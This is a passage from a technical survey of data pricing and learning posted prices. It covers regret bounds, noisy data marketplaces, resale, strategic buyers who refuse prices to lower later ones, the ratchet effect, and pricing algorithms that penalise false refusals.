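If an adversary chooses the sequence of types, regret is of order m^(3/2) · √T, or 800 in the same case. The algorithm gives each curve a random initial credit and then posts the one with the highest total. After a sale, each curve is credited with what that buyer would have paid under it. After a refusal, each curve is credited with the combined payments it would have collected from all the types that would have refused the posted curve. This overstates the lost revenue, but it moves the seller towards curves that could have made a sale. If every visitor revealed her type, regret could be as low as √(mT), or 200.

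Computation is a bigger obstacle. Under diminishing returns, the work per visitor grows like J^m · T^(3m/2). With J = 1 and 10,000 visitors, that is about 10¹² steps for two types, and each additional type multiplies the work by a million. Finding the best curve is NP-hard even when the seller knows the frequencies, so a fast exact method for many types is unlikely.

### When the value curves are wrong

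The seller's accuracy tests measure what its data are worth to a customer with no other data. Ai, Lyu and colleagues (2024) emphasize in *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* that a dataset's value also depends on what data the buyer already has. A newspaper's archive, for example, adds less to a system that already contains other newspapers. If accuracy with n records is 1 − 1/√n, 300 records give a company with no data an accuracy of about 0.94, but add only 0.05 for a company that already has 100 similar records. Even if both companies are training the same model, they are different types in Chen and colleagues' terms, and the seller's tests would not distinguish them.

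Ai and colleagues also show that, in their regression model, a seller who can produce any data a customer requests can charge each buyer the full amount that data is worth to them. A seller limited to data it has already collected generally can't. In the example with two bundles, B gets a discount because A's 10 records are also useful to her. If the seller could choose 10 records that helped only A, it could charge A 0.2 and B 0.9, and earn 0.55 per visitor.

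Buyers may not know their own value curves either, because they can't check the quality of data before buying. Free samples would help, but *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) finds that sellers may all choose to offer none. A buyer who learns from a sample that the data is good may also learn that she needs fewer records. But with enough competing sellers, each offers as many free samples as the rules allow.

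### Selling the same data at different quality

A seller can vary quality instead of quantity. *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace* (2018) describes a broker that adds random noise to a trained model and charges less for noisier versions. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) also uses noise, in a marketplace that learns its price from bids.

In some data marketplaces, buyers bid for accuracy rather than for particular datasets. A logistics company can't tell in advance which shops' visitor counts will improve its demand forecasts, but it may know that each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1,000. It submits this figure and its forecasting task. The marketplace trains a model on the data, measures the improvement and charges accordingly.

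If the bid b is at least the current price p, the marketplace uses clean data. If the bid is lower, it adds noise in proportion to p − b. For yes-or-no data, it can instead keep each entry with probability b/p and set the rest to zero. Let G(z) be the improvement that a bid of z would bring. The buyer pays

b · G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz,

a rule that comes from Myerson's work on auctions.

Suppose the improvement is proportional to the bid until the bid reaches the price, so that G(z) = z/p up to p and 1 above it. With p = 0.8, a buyer who values a full improvement at 0.4 and bids 0.4 gets half the improvement, worth 0.2 to her, and pays 0.1, for a gain of 0.1. If she bids 0.2, she gets a quarter of the improvement and pays 0.025. If she bids 0.6, she gets three quarters and pays 0.225. In both cases she gains only 0.075. The rule makes honest bidding optimal whenever a higher bid never reduces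 accuracy. It does not verify her description of the task, which the model assumes is honest.

Noise can reduce revenue, though. If valuations are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and accuracy behaves as in this example, the best setting is p = 0.75, which earns 0.1875 per buyer. Selling clean data at 0.5, and giving nothing to buyers who won't pay that price, earns 0.25. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) uses this all-or-nothing rule in a similar marketplace.

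Agarwal and colleagues reply that Myerson's proof that a single take-it-or-leave-it price is best does not cover buyers with different tasks. If one dataset helps only hedge funds and another helps only shops, the seller should price them separately. This argument supports having several prices, but not adding noise. Their own marketplace uses one price for all its data, because the work of learning separate prices would grow exponentially with the number of datasets.

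Before each buyer arrives, the marketplace draws a price at random from a list, using weights that reflect past results, as Exp3 does. Unlike Exp3, it can update all the weights at once, because a bid shows what every price on the list would have earned. Total regret over T buyers is of order √(T log T), or about 300 for 10,000 buyers, ignoring constants. The truthfulness guarantee covers only a single round, since a buyer who returns might bid low to bring later prices down.

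The marketplace must also divide the revenue among the data's suppliers. Under the Shapley value, two suppliers with identical data get half each, but one of them could upload a second copy and collect two thirds. Agarwal and colleagues therefore reduce the payment for data that resemble other data on sale. If each other identical dataset halves the payment for a dataset, a supplier gets 25% of the revenue without copying and about 17% with a second copy. Half the revenue then goes to neither supplier even when nobody uploads a copy. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when suppliers are anonymous, no rule can both prevent gains from copying and pay out all the revenue.

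### An auction first and a posted price afterwards

Bids are informative, but buyers who arrive later may not want to wait for an auction. In *Learn then Decide* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the seller holds an auction among the buyers present when a dataset comes out, then posts a price for everyone who arrives afterwards.

The seller divides the bidders at random into two groups and calculates the best price for each group from the other group's bids. Anyone who bids at least her group's price must buy at that price. The seller later posts the higher of the two prices.

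Suppose the first group bids 4, 7 and 9, and the second bids 3, 5 and 8. The price that would earn the most from the first group is 7, which two of its members would pay, so the second group faces a price of 7. The best price for the second group is 5, so the first group faces 5. Two bidders buy at 5 and one buys at 7, and later visitors see a price of 7. (The published method first smooths the bids into an estimated distribution.)

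A bidder can't lower her own price, because it depends only on the other group's bids. She can influence the other group's price, but the posted price is never below her own price, so she gains nothing by bidding low and waiting. Honest bidding is therefore best for a buyer who wants only this dataset. The argument does not extend to returning buyers, because the seller uses early bids to price later releases, and a company that buys one release may well want the next.

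With n bids, the revenue lost per later visitor is at most of order n^(−2/3) · log n. If earlier datasets attracted similar patterns of bids, the seller can use them to improve its estimate, which reduces the loss to order (log n)²/n. The second expression shrinks faster as n grows, but at 200 bids the two are about 0.155 and 0.140, so in theory the improvement is small at realistic numbers of bids.

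In simulations with 10 to 200 bidders per dataset, the version that used earlier bids had the lowest regret, and its advantage was greatest with few bidders. Gao and colleagues also tested it on bids from a US auction of radio spectrum, in which 70 bidders competed for 1,614 licenses. They found the same pattern, but took logarithms of the bids before calculating revenue. For the type of license used in the test, this compressed bids of about $1,000 to more than $800 million into a scale from 1 to 10. The price that maximizes revenue on this scale may not maximize it in dollars, so the test is weak evidence of what a seller would earn.

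### Splitting orders and reselling data

A buyer may try to assemble a large bundle from cheap small ones. This saves no money in the example with A and B, where ten bundles of 10 records cost 2. But Chen and colleagues' method could also produce a curve that charges 0.2 for 10 records and 0.85 for 40, and a buyer could then get 40 records for 0.8 by buying four small bundles.

Whether the buyer gains depends on which records she receives. If the seller picks 10 of its 100 records at random for each order, four orders contain about 34 different records on average. In Chen and colleagues' main example, everyone who buys n records gets the first n, so four orders of 10 all contain the same 10 records.

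Splitting is more of a problem with noisy versions, because a buyer can average copies with independent noise, as with repeated query answers, and their precisions (one divided by the variance) add up. *Dealer* (2020), which describes a marketplace for trained models, gives two conditions for preventing this arbitrage. A better version must never cost less than a worse one, and a version with precision x + y must never cost more than versions with precisions x and y bought separately. Under the second condition, called subadditivity, a seller using the curve above would have to lower the price of 40 records from 0.85 to 0.8.

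Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Linear Pricing Restores Tractability for a Data Seller*, show why a seller might prefer a price curve that violates subadditivity. In their model, buyers have fixed budgets and value a dataset in proportion to the share they buy. Suppose one buyer values the full dataset at 1, and another values it at 4 but can spend only 1.5. At the best constant rate, the full dataset costs 1 and both buyers take all of it, so the seller earns 2. The seller can instead charge that rate for the first five sixths and four times that rate for the rest. The first buyer then stops at five sixths and pays 0.83, while the second buys everything for 1.5, so revenue rises to 2.33.

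The second buyer could open two accounts and buy five sixths at the low rate with each, but she would get mostly or entirely the same records twice. In this model, such curves can earn up to twice as much as constant rates, and the seller can calculate the best ones in polynomial time even with many buyers. But the seller must already know every buyer's values and budget, so the model involves no learning.

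Resale is harder to prevent. If B could resell, she might buy the full dataset and offer A 10 records for less than 0.2. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) models a seller and buyers who meet in pairs at random times and split the gain from each trade equally. If there are two buyers who each value the information at 1 and can't resell it, each pays 0.5. If they can resell it, the first buyer competes with the original seller to supply the second. Either seller would lose the sale by waiting, but the second buyer would lose only a little time, so the price the second buyer pays falls towards zero as meetings become more frequent.

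Buyers who expect this prefer to wait for the low price. The seller can still charge 0.5 by naming one buyer and refusing to sell to anyone else until she has bought. It earns a substantial amount from only one buyer, however many there are.

Agarwal and colleagues' marketplace limits resale by giving buyers predictions but never the underlying data. Ali and colleagues instead propose that the seller withhold the information until it has sold worthless tokens to all buyers but one. The buyer without a token must then pay 0.5 for the information, and the token holders get it afterwards for almost nothing. A token therefore saves its holder nearly 0.5, so buyers will pay nearly that much for one, and the seller earns about as much as if resale were impossible.

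## Why a returning buyer may refuse prices worth paying

Most of the regret guarantees for posted prices assume myopic buyers. A returning buyer can do better by refusing some prices below her valuation, and she can gain a great deal if her answers in a short test determine hundreds of later prices.

### A thousand offers to one buyer

Suppose a company buys items one at a time from the same data seller and values each at 0.9. The seller posts a price of 0.8 for 50 rounds and 0.2 for the next 50, then posts whichever price earned more for another 900 rounds. If the company accepts every offer, 0.8 earns more in the test, but if it refuses 0.8 every time and accepts 0.2, then 0.2 earns more.

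| Rounds | Buyer accepts everything | Buyer refuses 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50, at 0.8 | She gains 5, seller earns 40 | Both get 0 |
| 51 to 100, at 0.2 | She gains 35, seller earns 10 | She gains 35, seller earns 10 |
| 101 to 1,000 | At 0.8, she gains 90, seller earns 720 | At 0.2, she gains 630, seller earns 180 |
| Total | She gains 130, seller earns 770 | She gains 665, seller earns 190 |

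By refusing, the buyer loses 5 during the test and gains 540 afterwards, for a net gain of 535. The seller loses 580, which is 45 more than the buyer gains, because 50 items worth 0.9 each go unsold.

She doesn't have to refuse 0.8 every time. The seller earns 10 while testing the price of 0.2, so the buyer can accept 0.8 up to 12 times, for a total of 9.6, and still get the lower price. Accepting 0.8 the full 12 times raises her gain to 666.2.

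### Why ordinary regret looks small

Measured by ordinary regret, the seller did better against the buyer who misled it than against the truthful buyer. The misleading buyer always refuses 0.8, so a fixed price of 0.2 would have earned 200. The seller earned 190, so its regret was 10. It earned 770 from the truthful buyer, when the better of its two prices would have earned 800, so its regret was 30.

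*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) argues that a guarantee of low regret is nearly useless against a strategic buyer. Ordinary regret treats the buyer's answers as fixed, and 0.2 was the best price for those answers. Exp3's guarantee against an adversary has the same weakness. An algorithm with lower regret leaves the seller worse off, because it moves to the low price sooner.

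A stricter measure called policy regret accounts for how an opponent would have reacted to a different price. It doesn't solve the problem either, because the buyer could refuse every price above 0.2, whatever the seller does. Posting 0.8 throughout would then have earned nothing.

Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller with one who posts the best fixed price to a truthful buyer. They call the difference strategic regret:

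Strategic regret = T · R(p*) − E[a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a_T p_T].

Here a_t is 1 if the buyer accepts the price p_t and 0 if she refuses, and she chooses her answers to maximize her total gain against the seller's algorithm. If she has the same valuation v in every round, the best fixed price is v and the first term is Tv. In the example, Tv is 900 and the seller earns 199.6 when she plays her best strategy, so strategic regret is about 700.

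### Impatient buyers

A buyer who misleads the seller loses something now and benefits later, so an impatient buyer has less reason to do it. To model this impatience, Amin and colleagues multiply the buyer's gain in round t by a discount factor γ_t, which never rises from one round to the next, but they do not discount the seller's revenue.

Suppose she values a gain in each round at 0.9 times the same gain one round earlier. Refusing 0.8 for 50 rounds then costs her a discounted total of about 0.99. The lower price saves her 0.6 in each of the last 900 rounds, but at the start those savings total only 0.00016 in discounted value. Even the cheapest way of misleading the seller, accepting 12 times and then refusing 38 times, costs her 0.28. So she does best to answer honestly, and the seller earns 770.

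The sum of the discount factors is the buyer's effective horizon:

T_γ = γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_T.

If γ_t = γ^(t−1), the buyer's effective horizon is (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). This is close to 10 when γ = 0.9 and T is large, and it equals T when she does not discount. In the example, misleading the seller becomes profitable for the buyer when γ reaches about 0.975, an effective horizon of about 40 rounds.

Ordinary interest rates don't make a buyer nearly this impatient. If a company values next year's gains 5% less than today's and receives one offer a day, its discount factor is about 0.99986 per round, and its effective horizon over 1,000 offers is about 933. Amin and colleagues give online advertising as an example of stronger impatience, because a shop wants to reach people who have just looked at its products, and an ad for a film is almost worthless long after the release. A company that needs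 the same data feed every month has less reason to hurry.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Amin and colleagues prove that for every pricing algorithm, there is a valuation at which strategic regret is at least T_γ/12. Against a buyer who doesn't discount, strategic regret therefore grows in proportion to T, and the average loss per round never shrinks to zero.

The proof turns the repeated trade into a single sale. For each possible valuation, the seller works out the buyer's best strategy against its algorithm and lists the resulting prices and answers. It then asks a buyer who wants only one item to report her valuation, takes the list for that valuation, and draws one round from it at random, choosing round t with probability γ_t/T_γ. If the answer in that round was yes, she gets the item at that round's price. In the example without discounting, a buyer who reports 0.9 gets the item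 with probability 96.2% and pays 0.1996 on average.

If she misreports in the single sale, she gets the average result of imitating another buyer in the repeated trade. That strategy was available to her there, so it can't beat her best one, and she has no reason to misreport. She also can't lose on average, because she could have refused every offer in the repeated trade.

No single sale with these two properties can collect nearly the full valuation from every buyer. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they average 0.5, but Myerson's result limits the seller's average revenue to 0.25. The seller therefore loses at least 0.25 for at least one valuation, a stronger bound than the 1/12 that Amin and colleagues use.

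The last step shows that the seller's total loss over all rounds is at least T_γ times its loss in the single sale. This is clear if the buyer never pays more than her valuation, since the seller counts later losses in full. But a seller could demand a very high price today in return for free items later. Amin and colleagues prove that the bound still holds under such schemes.

Zuo (2026), in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, gives a proof that shows more directly where the seller loses revenue. Suppose the buyer values each item at either 0.5 or 1, and let q be the share of rounds, weighted by the discount factors, in which the lower type gets the item. The lower type pays at most 0.5 per item on average, so the higher type could imitate her and gain at least 0.5 · q · T_γ. The seller must leave the higher type at least that much. Reducing q makes imitation less attractive, but the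 seller then forgoes sales to the lower type worth at least 0.5 · (1 − q) · T_γ.

The two losses add up to T_γ/2, so one of them is at least T_γ/4. If the effective horizon T_γ is 10, this lower bound is 2.5, however many rounds there are. For 1,000 rounds without discounting, it is 250. Zuo's proof also covers menus, so the seller can't avoid this loss by offering several options at once.

The seller can still learn a patient buyer's valuation quickly by posting random prices that don't depend on her answers, because she then has no reason to lie. But it can't profit from what it learns without letting her answers affect later prices, which gives her a reason to lie again.

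### Equal patience and the ratchet effect

Economists reached similar conclusions earlier for sellers who know the distribution of valuations from the start. If buyer and seller discount the future equally and the seller can commit to its future prices, its best plan is to repeat the price it would charge in a single sale. According to Zuo, this result is known as "false dynamics" because the best dynamic mechanism is a static one. In *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (2005), Alessandro Acquisti and Hal Varian also found that a seller who can commit can use purchases to separate high-value from low-value customers, but never gains by doing so when customers are rational and their valuations are constant.

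The reasoning is again that a repeated trade earning more per round could be turned into a better single sale. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, credit the argument to a 1984 paper by David Baron and David Besanko. They also note that a discount factor of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance that the trade ends after each round. But the seller's future revenue is then just as uncertain as the buyer's future gains. A seller can profit from learning only if it is more patient than the buyer, and the chance that the buyer will leave doesn't by itself make it so.

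The seller does even worse if it can't commit to ignoring what it learns, a case Hart and Tirole (1988) study in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*. Suppose a buyer values a daily data feed at either 0.9 or 0.2, and there are two days left. If accepting a price p today proves that she is the 0.9 type, the seller will charge 0.9 tomorrow, and she gains 0.9 − p in total. If refusing proves that she is the 0.2 type, she pays 0.2 tomorrow and gains 0.7. The 0.9 type therefore accepts today only if p is at most 0.2, but the 0.2 type would accept that price too, so no price today can fully separate the two.

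This is called the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole (1988) found it in a relationship between a regulator and a firm that knows its own efficiency better than the regulator does. A firm that reveals that it is efficient can expect tougher terms later, so firms that differ in efficiency tend to behave alike at first.

Over many rounds the effect can destroy nearly all the seller's revenue. Devanur and colleagues explain that a seller who cannot commit to future prices sets the price at the buyer's lowest possible valuation in all but a fixed number of final rounds. Hart and Tirole showed this for two possible valuations, and Klaus Schmidt for any finite number. If valuations are evenly spread between 0 and 1, total revenue stays below a constant however long the trade lasts, whereas full commitment would bring in 250 over 1,000 rounds. If the seller promises only never to raise the price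 after a purchase, as in a fixed-price phone contract, revenue is about √(T/2) over T rounds, or 22 over 1,000 rounds.

These predictions depend on which equilibrium the two sides play. *Repeated Sales with Multiple Strategic Buyers* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) shows that with a single buyer and no commitment, almost any revenue is possible in some equilibrium. But only the zero-revenue equilibrium satisfies certain natural restrictions on how the two sides behave.

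### Commitment, understanding and identity

In the example, the seller announces its algorithm and commits to it. Mohri and Muñoz Medina call this a standard assumption that also matches practice on advertising exchanges. A seller that could change its algorithm might grow suspicious after 50 refusals and try 0.8 again later. But because of the ratchet effect, this freedom would probably hurt the seller, since the buyer would expect the seller to use anything she revealed.

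The buyer must also understand the algorithm, at least roughly. Against many learning algorithms, she can refuse high prices and wait. Mohri and Muñoz Medina point out that if the seller finds her valuation by repeatedly halving the range, a single false refusal can push later prices below half her valuation. Against other algorithms, small mistakes hurt her. If the buyer in the example refuses 0.8 only 37 times instead of 38, that price earns 10.4 in the test and the seller keeps charging it. Her total gain is then 126.3, less than if she had been honest.

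The seller must also recognize the buyer when she returns. Liang's lecture notes *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* compare a seller's profits from anonymous and identified buyers of a service it sells period by period. With anonymous buyers, a seller who can't commit earns as much as one who can, because each purchase is in effect a one-time sale. With identified buyers, the seller earns less because of the ratchet effect. A long-term contract that the two sides may later renegotiate recovers part of the lost profit.

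Online sellers often have an incomplete record of a buyer's past purchases, such as one from browser cookies. *Repeated trade with imperfect information about previous transactions* (Dilmé, 2025) models a buyer who meets one seller after another, each of whom sees a noisy record of her purchases. When the record is almost pure noise, prices approach what a seller would charge in a single sale. When it is very accurate, they approach the lowest value a buyer might place on the good. Between these extremes, a more accurate record leads sellers to offer low prices more often or high-value buyers to refuse high prices more often.

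The buyer therefore tends to benefit from a more accurate record. In this model, a privacy rule that adds noise to an already poor record raises prices and makes buyers worse off. This result depends on buyers knowing that sellers are watching them. A buyer who accepts every price up to her valuation does not get the benefit of a more accurate record.

### Evidence from search advertising

The study of strategic buying that computer scientists usually cite is about auctions rather than posted prices. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) examined bids from June 2002 to June 2003 on 1,000 leading search terms at Overture, which later became part of Yahoo. An advertiser generally paid its own bid for each click, and higher bids got better positions on the page.

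Bids on most terms followed a sawtooth pattern. Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. They outbid each other a cent at a time until the second bids $0.61. The first then drops to the minimum of $0.05, since it can't profitably win the top position, and the second follows it down to $0.06. Then they start outbidding each other again. Overture supplied software that adjusted bids this way, so advertisers could bid strategically without working out the tactic themselves.

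Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's revenue with an estimate of what it would have earned from an auction where advertisers do best by bidding honestly. That auction would have earned about 7% more per term on search terms that averaged at least ten bidders, but about 34% less across all terms. They took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its valuation, so both estimates are probably too low. Still, the estimates show a clear loss from strategic bidding only where competition was strong.

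By 2005, both Google and Yahoo had moved to auctions based on second prices. That year, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten search terms about every seven minutes for 12 days. The median time before the top ad changed was 14 minutes on each site, though on some Yahoo terms the same ad stayed on top for days. If advertisers had bid their valuations, the order should have changed only when those valuations did.

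These advertisers were reacting to rivals' bids, which they could undercut or outbid within minutes. A buyer who refuses a posted price to mislead a learning algorithm must give up something she wants and wait for the benefit. The sawtooth pattern shows that companies adjust their bids when doing so is profitable, but not that they will make this kind of sacrifice.

Amin and colleagues and Mohri and Muñoz Medina both cite the study as evidence that buyers are strategic. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's experiments use a simulated buyer who tries a range of false valuations and keeps the one that gains her the most, so the experiments measure how an algorithm performs if buyers behave this way. It is harder to find out whether real buyers do, because a seller who sees a refusal can't tell whether the price was more than the buyer thought the good was worth or the buyer was hoping for a lower price.

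## Pricing algorithms that make refusals costly

A seller can discourage false refusals by making the buyer give up more now than she can gain from lower prices later. This works only if the buyer is impatient, because the seller relies on her discounting later gains. This section's running example is a buyer who values every item at 0.9 and discounts by a factor of γ = 0.9 per round, so her effective horizon T_γ is about 10. Over 10,000 rounds, a seller who knew her valuation would earn 9,000. Regret here means strategic regret.

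### Lowering the price in small steps

Amin and colleagues proposed a rule called Monotone. The seller starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by β, slightly below 1, each time the buyer refuses. The price stays the same when the buyer accepts. They prove that once the buyer finds it worthwhile to accept a price, she goes on accepting it.

Refusing a price p costs the buyer v − p now and lowers all later prices by (1 − β)p. In a long trade the discount factors of the later rounds add up to γ/(1 − γ), so she accepts as soon as

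v − p ≥ (1 − β)p · γ/(1 − γ).

Amin and colleagues set β = √T/(1 + √T), which is about 0.99 for 10,000 rounds. A truthful buyer with a valuation of 0.9 would refuse 11 prices and then pay 0.896, for a regret of about 47. The strategic buyer holds out until the price is below 0.826, so she refuses 20 prices and then pays 0.820, for a regret of about 821.

In general the regret is at most of order T_γ · √T, and the seller doesn't need to know γ to choose β. The guarantee is useful only if T_γ is well below √T. With 10,000 rounds and an effective horizon T_γ of 100, T_γ · √T equals the number of rounds.

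### Separating testing from earning

Monotone is designed for a buyer who values every item equally. If her valuation is instead a new random draw each round, one refusal reveals little about later rounds. For this case, Amin and colleagues propose a second algorithm, Phased. The seller chooses from a finite list of prices and divides time into phases, each twice as long as the one before. In a phase of n rounds, the seller first offers each price about n^α times, where α is between 0 and 1 and chosen in advance. For the rest of the phase, it charges the price that earned the most in this test. With α = 1/2, a phase of 8,192 rounds begins with about 90 offers at each price.

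The buyer answers honestly after the test, because the seller ignores those answers and starts the next phase with a new test. During the test, she can still refuse high prices to make them look unprofitable. With a longer test, this takes more refusals and a longer wait for the benefit, so the seller tests for longer than it would need to if it were only measuring demand.

Demand must also not change abruptly with price. Otherwise two nearly equal prices could earn very different revenue. The buyer would hardly care which of them she paid, so a lie that cost her very little could greatly reduce the seller's revenue.

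Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is of order T^α + T_γ^(1/α). With 10,000 rounds and T_γ = 10, setting α = 1/2 makes each term 100. With T_γ = 100, the best choice is α ≈ 0.71, which makes each term about 670. The full bound also grows with the square of the number of prices, and it is much larger if the two best prices earn almost the same.

### Why small steps cost at least √T

Monotone lowers the price until the buyer first accepts, then keeps it there. Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that no rule of this kind can have regret below order √T, even against a truthful buyer.

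Suppose the seller takes more than √T steps to lower the price from 1 to 0.5. A buyer who values the item at 0.5 then refuses more than √T offers, and the seller loses 0.5 on each refusal. If the seller takes fewer steps, at least one step is larger than 1/(2√T). A buyer whose valuation is just below the top of that step pays about 1/(2√T) less than her valuation in nearly all T rounds. The seller loses about √T/2 either way.

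A seller who knows γ can improve on Monotone's usual setting by cutting the price in smaller steps when the buyer is more patient. Setting β = 1 − 1/√(T_γ · T) gives regret of order √(T_γ · T). In the running example, the buyer refuses 43 prices and then pays 0.873, and regret falls from 821 to about 311. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that √(T_γ · T) is the best possible rate if each price cut is no larger than the one before.

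### Repeating a refused price

Faster searches have the opposite weakness, since one false refusal can rule out a wide range of prices. Mohri and Muñoz Medina use Kleinberg and Leighton's search from below, but their version moves down only after the buyer has refused a price r times.

A buyer who refuses falsely therefore gets nothing for r rounds. Even if she gained 1 in every round after that, those gains would be worth at most γ^r/(1 − γ) to her when she first refuses. With γ = 0.9 and r = 50, that is about 0.05, so she refuses falsely only if accepting would gain her less than that. With r = 100, the figure is below 0.0003.

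Long penalties also cost the seller money, because an honest buyer has to refuse r times too. With 10,000 rounds, the search has up to five phases, each ending in a refusal, so the penalties can cost 4.5r in the running example. But if the penalty is too short, a false refusal may hold the price down for the rest of the trade. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's bound is lowest, at 377, when the penalty is about 73 rounds.

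That is no better than the well-tuned Monotone rule's 311, but the penalised search does better in longer trades. Over a million rounds, it loses at most about 680, while the tuned Monotone rule loses about 3,100. For a buyer with a fixed γ, the search's regret is of order log T · log log T, because it has about log log T phases and needs a penalty of order log T in each. The penalty has to grow with T because a false refusal caps the price permanently, and even a small shortfall adds up over the remaining rounds.

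The seller has to know an upper limit on γ to choose r. But in Mohri and Muñoz Medina's simulations, the penalised search consistently did better than Monotone even when the seller didn't know γ and set r to log T.

### Going back to refused prices

Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, analyzes a search called PRRFES that does not need longer penalties in longer trades. Its main new feature is that it later offers prices above one that the buyer has refused. In each phase, the seller takes these steps:

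1. Starting from the last accepted price q, offer q + ε, q + 2ε and so on until the buyer refuses.
2. Repeat the refused price until she has refused it r times. If she accepts one of the repeats, continue as if she had accepted at once.
3. Charge the last accepted price for 1/ε rounds, whatever she answers.
4. Begin the next phase from that price, with ε squared.

The step ε is 1/2 in the first phase, then 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. In the running example, a penalty of r = 29 is enough to deter lying. The buyer accepts 0.5 in the first phase and refuses 1. If she falsely refuses 0.75 in the second phase, she immediately loses 0.15. After 29 refusals, she pays 0.5 for four rounds. In the third phase, the price rises from 0.5 in steps of 1/16, passes the 0.75 she refused and reaches 0.875. Discounted back to her first refusal of 0.75, the lower prices are worth only about 0.09 to her, less than the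 0.15 she lost by lying.

The seller never charges less than the last accepted price, so a false refusal can lower later prices by at most one step. With r = 29, the buyer refuses falsely only if her valuation is less than one step above the refused price, and so less than two steps above the last accepted price. In the 1/ε rounds that follow, the seller therefore loses less than 2ε per round, or less than 2 in total.

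The seller loses at most about 30 in each phase, nearly all of it from the penalty. The number of phases grows like log log T, and so does the regret for a fixed γ. In the running example, the bound is about 173 for 10,000 rounds and 190 for a million. The seller doesn't need to know how long the trade will last, but does need to know an upper limit on γ. Drutsa also shows that the log log T rate holds with shorter penalties than in the original analysis, such as 5 rounds instead of 8 when γ = 0.75 and 59 instead of 72 when γ = 0.95.

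### Consistent prices and linear regret

For a buyer whose value is fixed, Drutsa calls a pricing rule consistent if it never charges less than a price she has accepted or more than a price she has refused. Kleinberg and Leighton's search has this property. But if a consistent rule doesn't depend on the number of rounds, T, a strategic buyer can make its regret grow in proportion to T. This holds however impatient she is, and fixed penalties don't prevent it.

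Suppose the first price is 0.5, and a buyer can permanently lower the price to 0.4 by refusing 100 offers. A buyer who values the item at barely above 0.5 gains almost nothing by paying 0.5 or more. The gain from paying 0.4 starts 100 rounds later and is heavily discounted, but it is still larger if the valuation is close enough to 0.5. Such a buyer never lets the price rise above 0.5, so the seller loses at least a fixed amount per round for as long as the trade lasts. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's search is also consistent, but it avoids this problem only because its penalties get longer as T grows.

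Drutsa found one way to reach log log T regret without returning to refused prices: never lower the price. The seller starts at 0 and raises the price after each acceptance. A strategic buyer anticipates this and refuses a price she likes so that it won't rise. A truthful buyer with a valuation of 0.9 accepts 0 and 0.5, and the seller then asks 1. Since the price never falls, she never buys again. The method therefore has linear regret against truthful buyers, who are the easiest to learn from.

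### Waiting before using an answer

Penalties lose sales. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, instead have the seller wait before it acts on an answer. (In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy before the other responds, as a seller does by announcing its algorithm.) If every price depends only on answers that are at least D rounds old, a false refusal can't lower any price for D rounds. The later gains are then worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) to the buyer, and a delay of

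D = T_γ · log(T_γ/ε)

reduces this to at most ε. With T_γ = 10 and ε = 0.01, the delay is 70 rounds, and the buyer answers honestly unless the price is within 0.01 of her valuation.

A seller can add this delay to any bandit algorithm by running D copies in turn, so that each copy sets the price only once every D rounds, but this can multiply the regret by D. When the buyer's valuation is fixed, Haghtalab and colleagues use a modified binary search. The seller offers the midpoint of the possible range once, then charges a safe price, based on earlier answers, until the delay is over. The seller also allows for slightly false answers when narrowing the range. For example, if the range is 0 to 1 and the buyer accepts 0.5, the seller concludes only that her valuation is at least 0.25.

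Each test of a midpoint loses the seller at most 1, and about log T tests are enough. During the waits, the seller's loss per round is proportional to the width of the range, which shrinks by a quarter after each test. The total loss during the waits is about T_γ · log T_γ, so the total regret is of order log T + T_γ · log T_γ. Drutsa's bound multiplies T_γ · log T_γ by log log T, so waiting gives a better guarantee once T_γ is at least of order log T.

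The early waits are expensive for the seller. In the running example, the safe price is 0 during the first two waits, so the seller gives away 77 items that the buyer values at 0.9 each.

If valuations vary at random, the seller can offer all the remaining prices in turn and drop those that are clearly worse than the best. This schedule rarely changes, so a delay does little harm. When revenue has a smooth peak and demand doesn't change abruptly, regret is of order √T + T_γ, ignoring logarithmic factors. With T_γ = 100 and 10,000 rounds, the two terms add up to 200, compared with about 1,350 for Phased.

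The main versions require the seller to know γ. For a seller that doesn't, Haghtalab and colleagues propose running several searches in parallel, with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The searches with long enough delays produce reliable ranges for the valuation, and the seller looks for where the ranges overlap. In this version, T_γ multiplies the logarithmic terms.

### Two options for a returning buyer

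When a posted price is too high, the seller loses the whole sale. Even with a truthful buyer, these losses grow like log log T. Zuo avoids this growth with menus that offer either part of the item or all of it, like the two-option menus for one-time buyers.

A seller can learn a one-time buyer's valuation immediately by offering a menu. If the seller charges q²/2 for a share q of the item, a buyer with valuation v gains qv − q²/2, which is largest at q = v, so a buyer who values the item at 0.6 takes 60% of it. A returning buyer might take less so that her valuation looks lower. Zuo's method therefore narrows the range of possible valuations gradually, using two options at a time.

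Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's valuation v is between 0.5 and 1, and offers half the item for 0.25 or all of it for 0.625. The buyer gains 0.5v − 0.25 from half and v − 0.625 from the whole. These gains are equal at v = 0.75, the midpoint of the range, so she prefers half the item below that value and the whole item above it.

In general, if the range starts at a and has width δ, the options are a share of 1 − δ for (1 − δ)a and the whole item for a + δ²/2. The buyer's gain from the whole item exceeds her gain from the smaller share by

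δ · (v − m),

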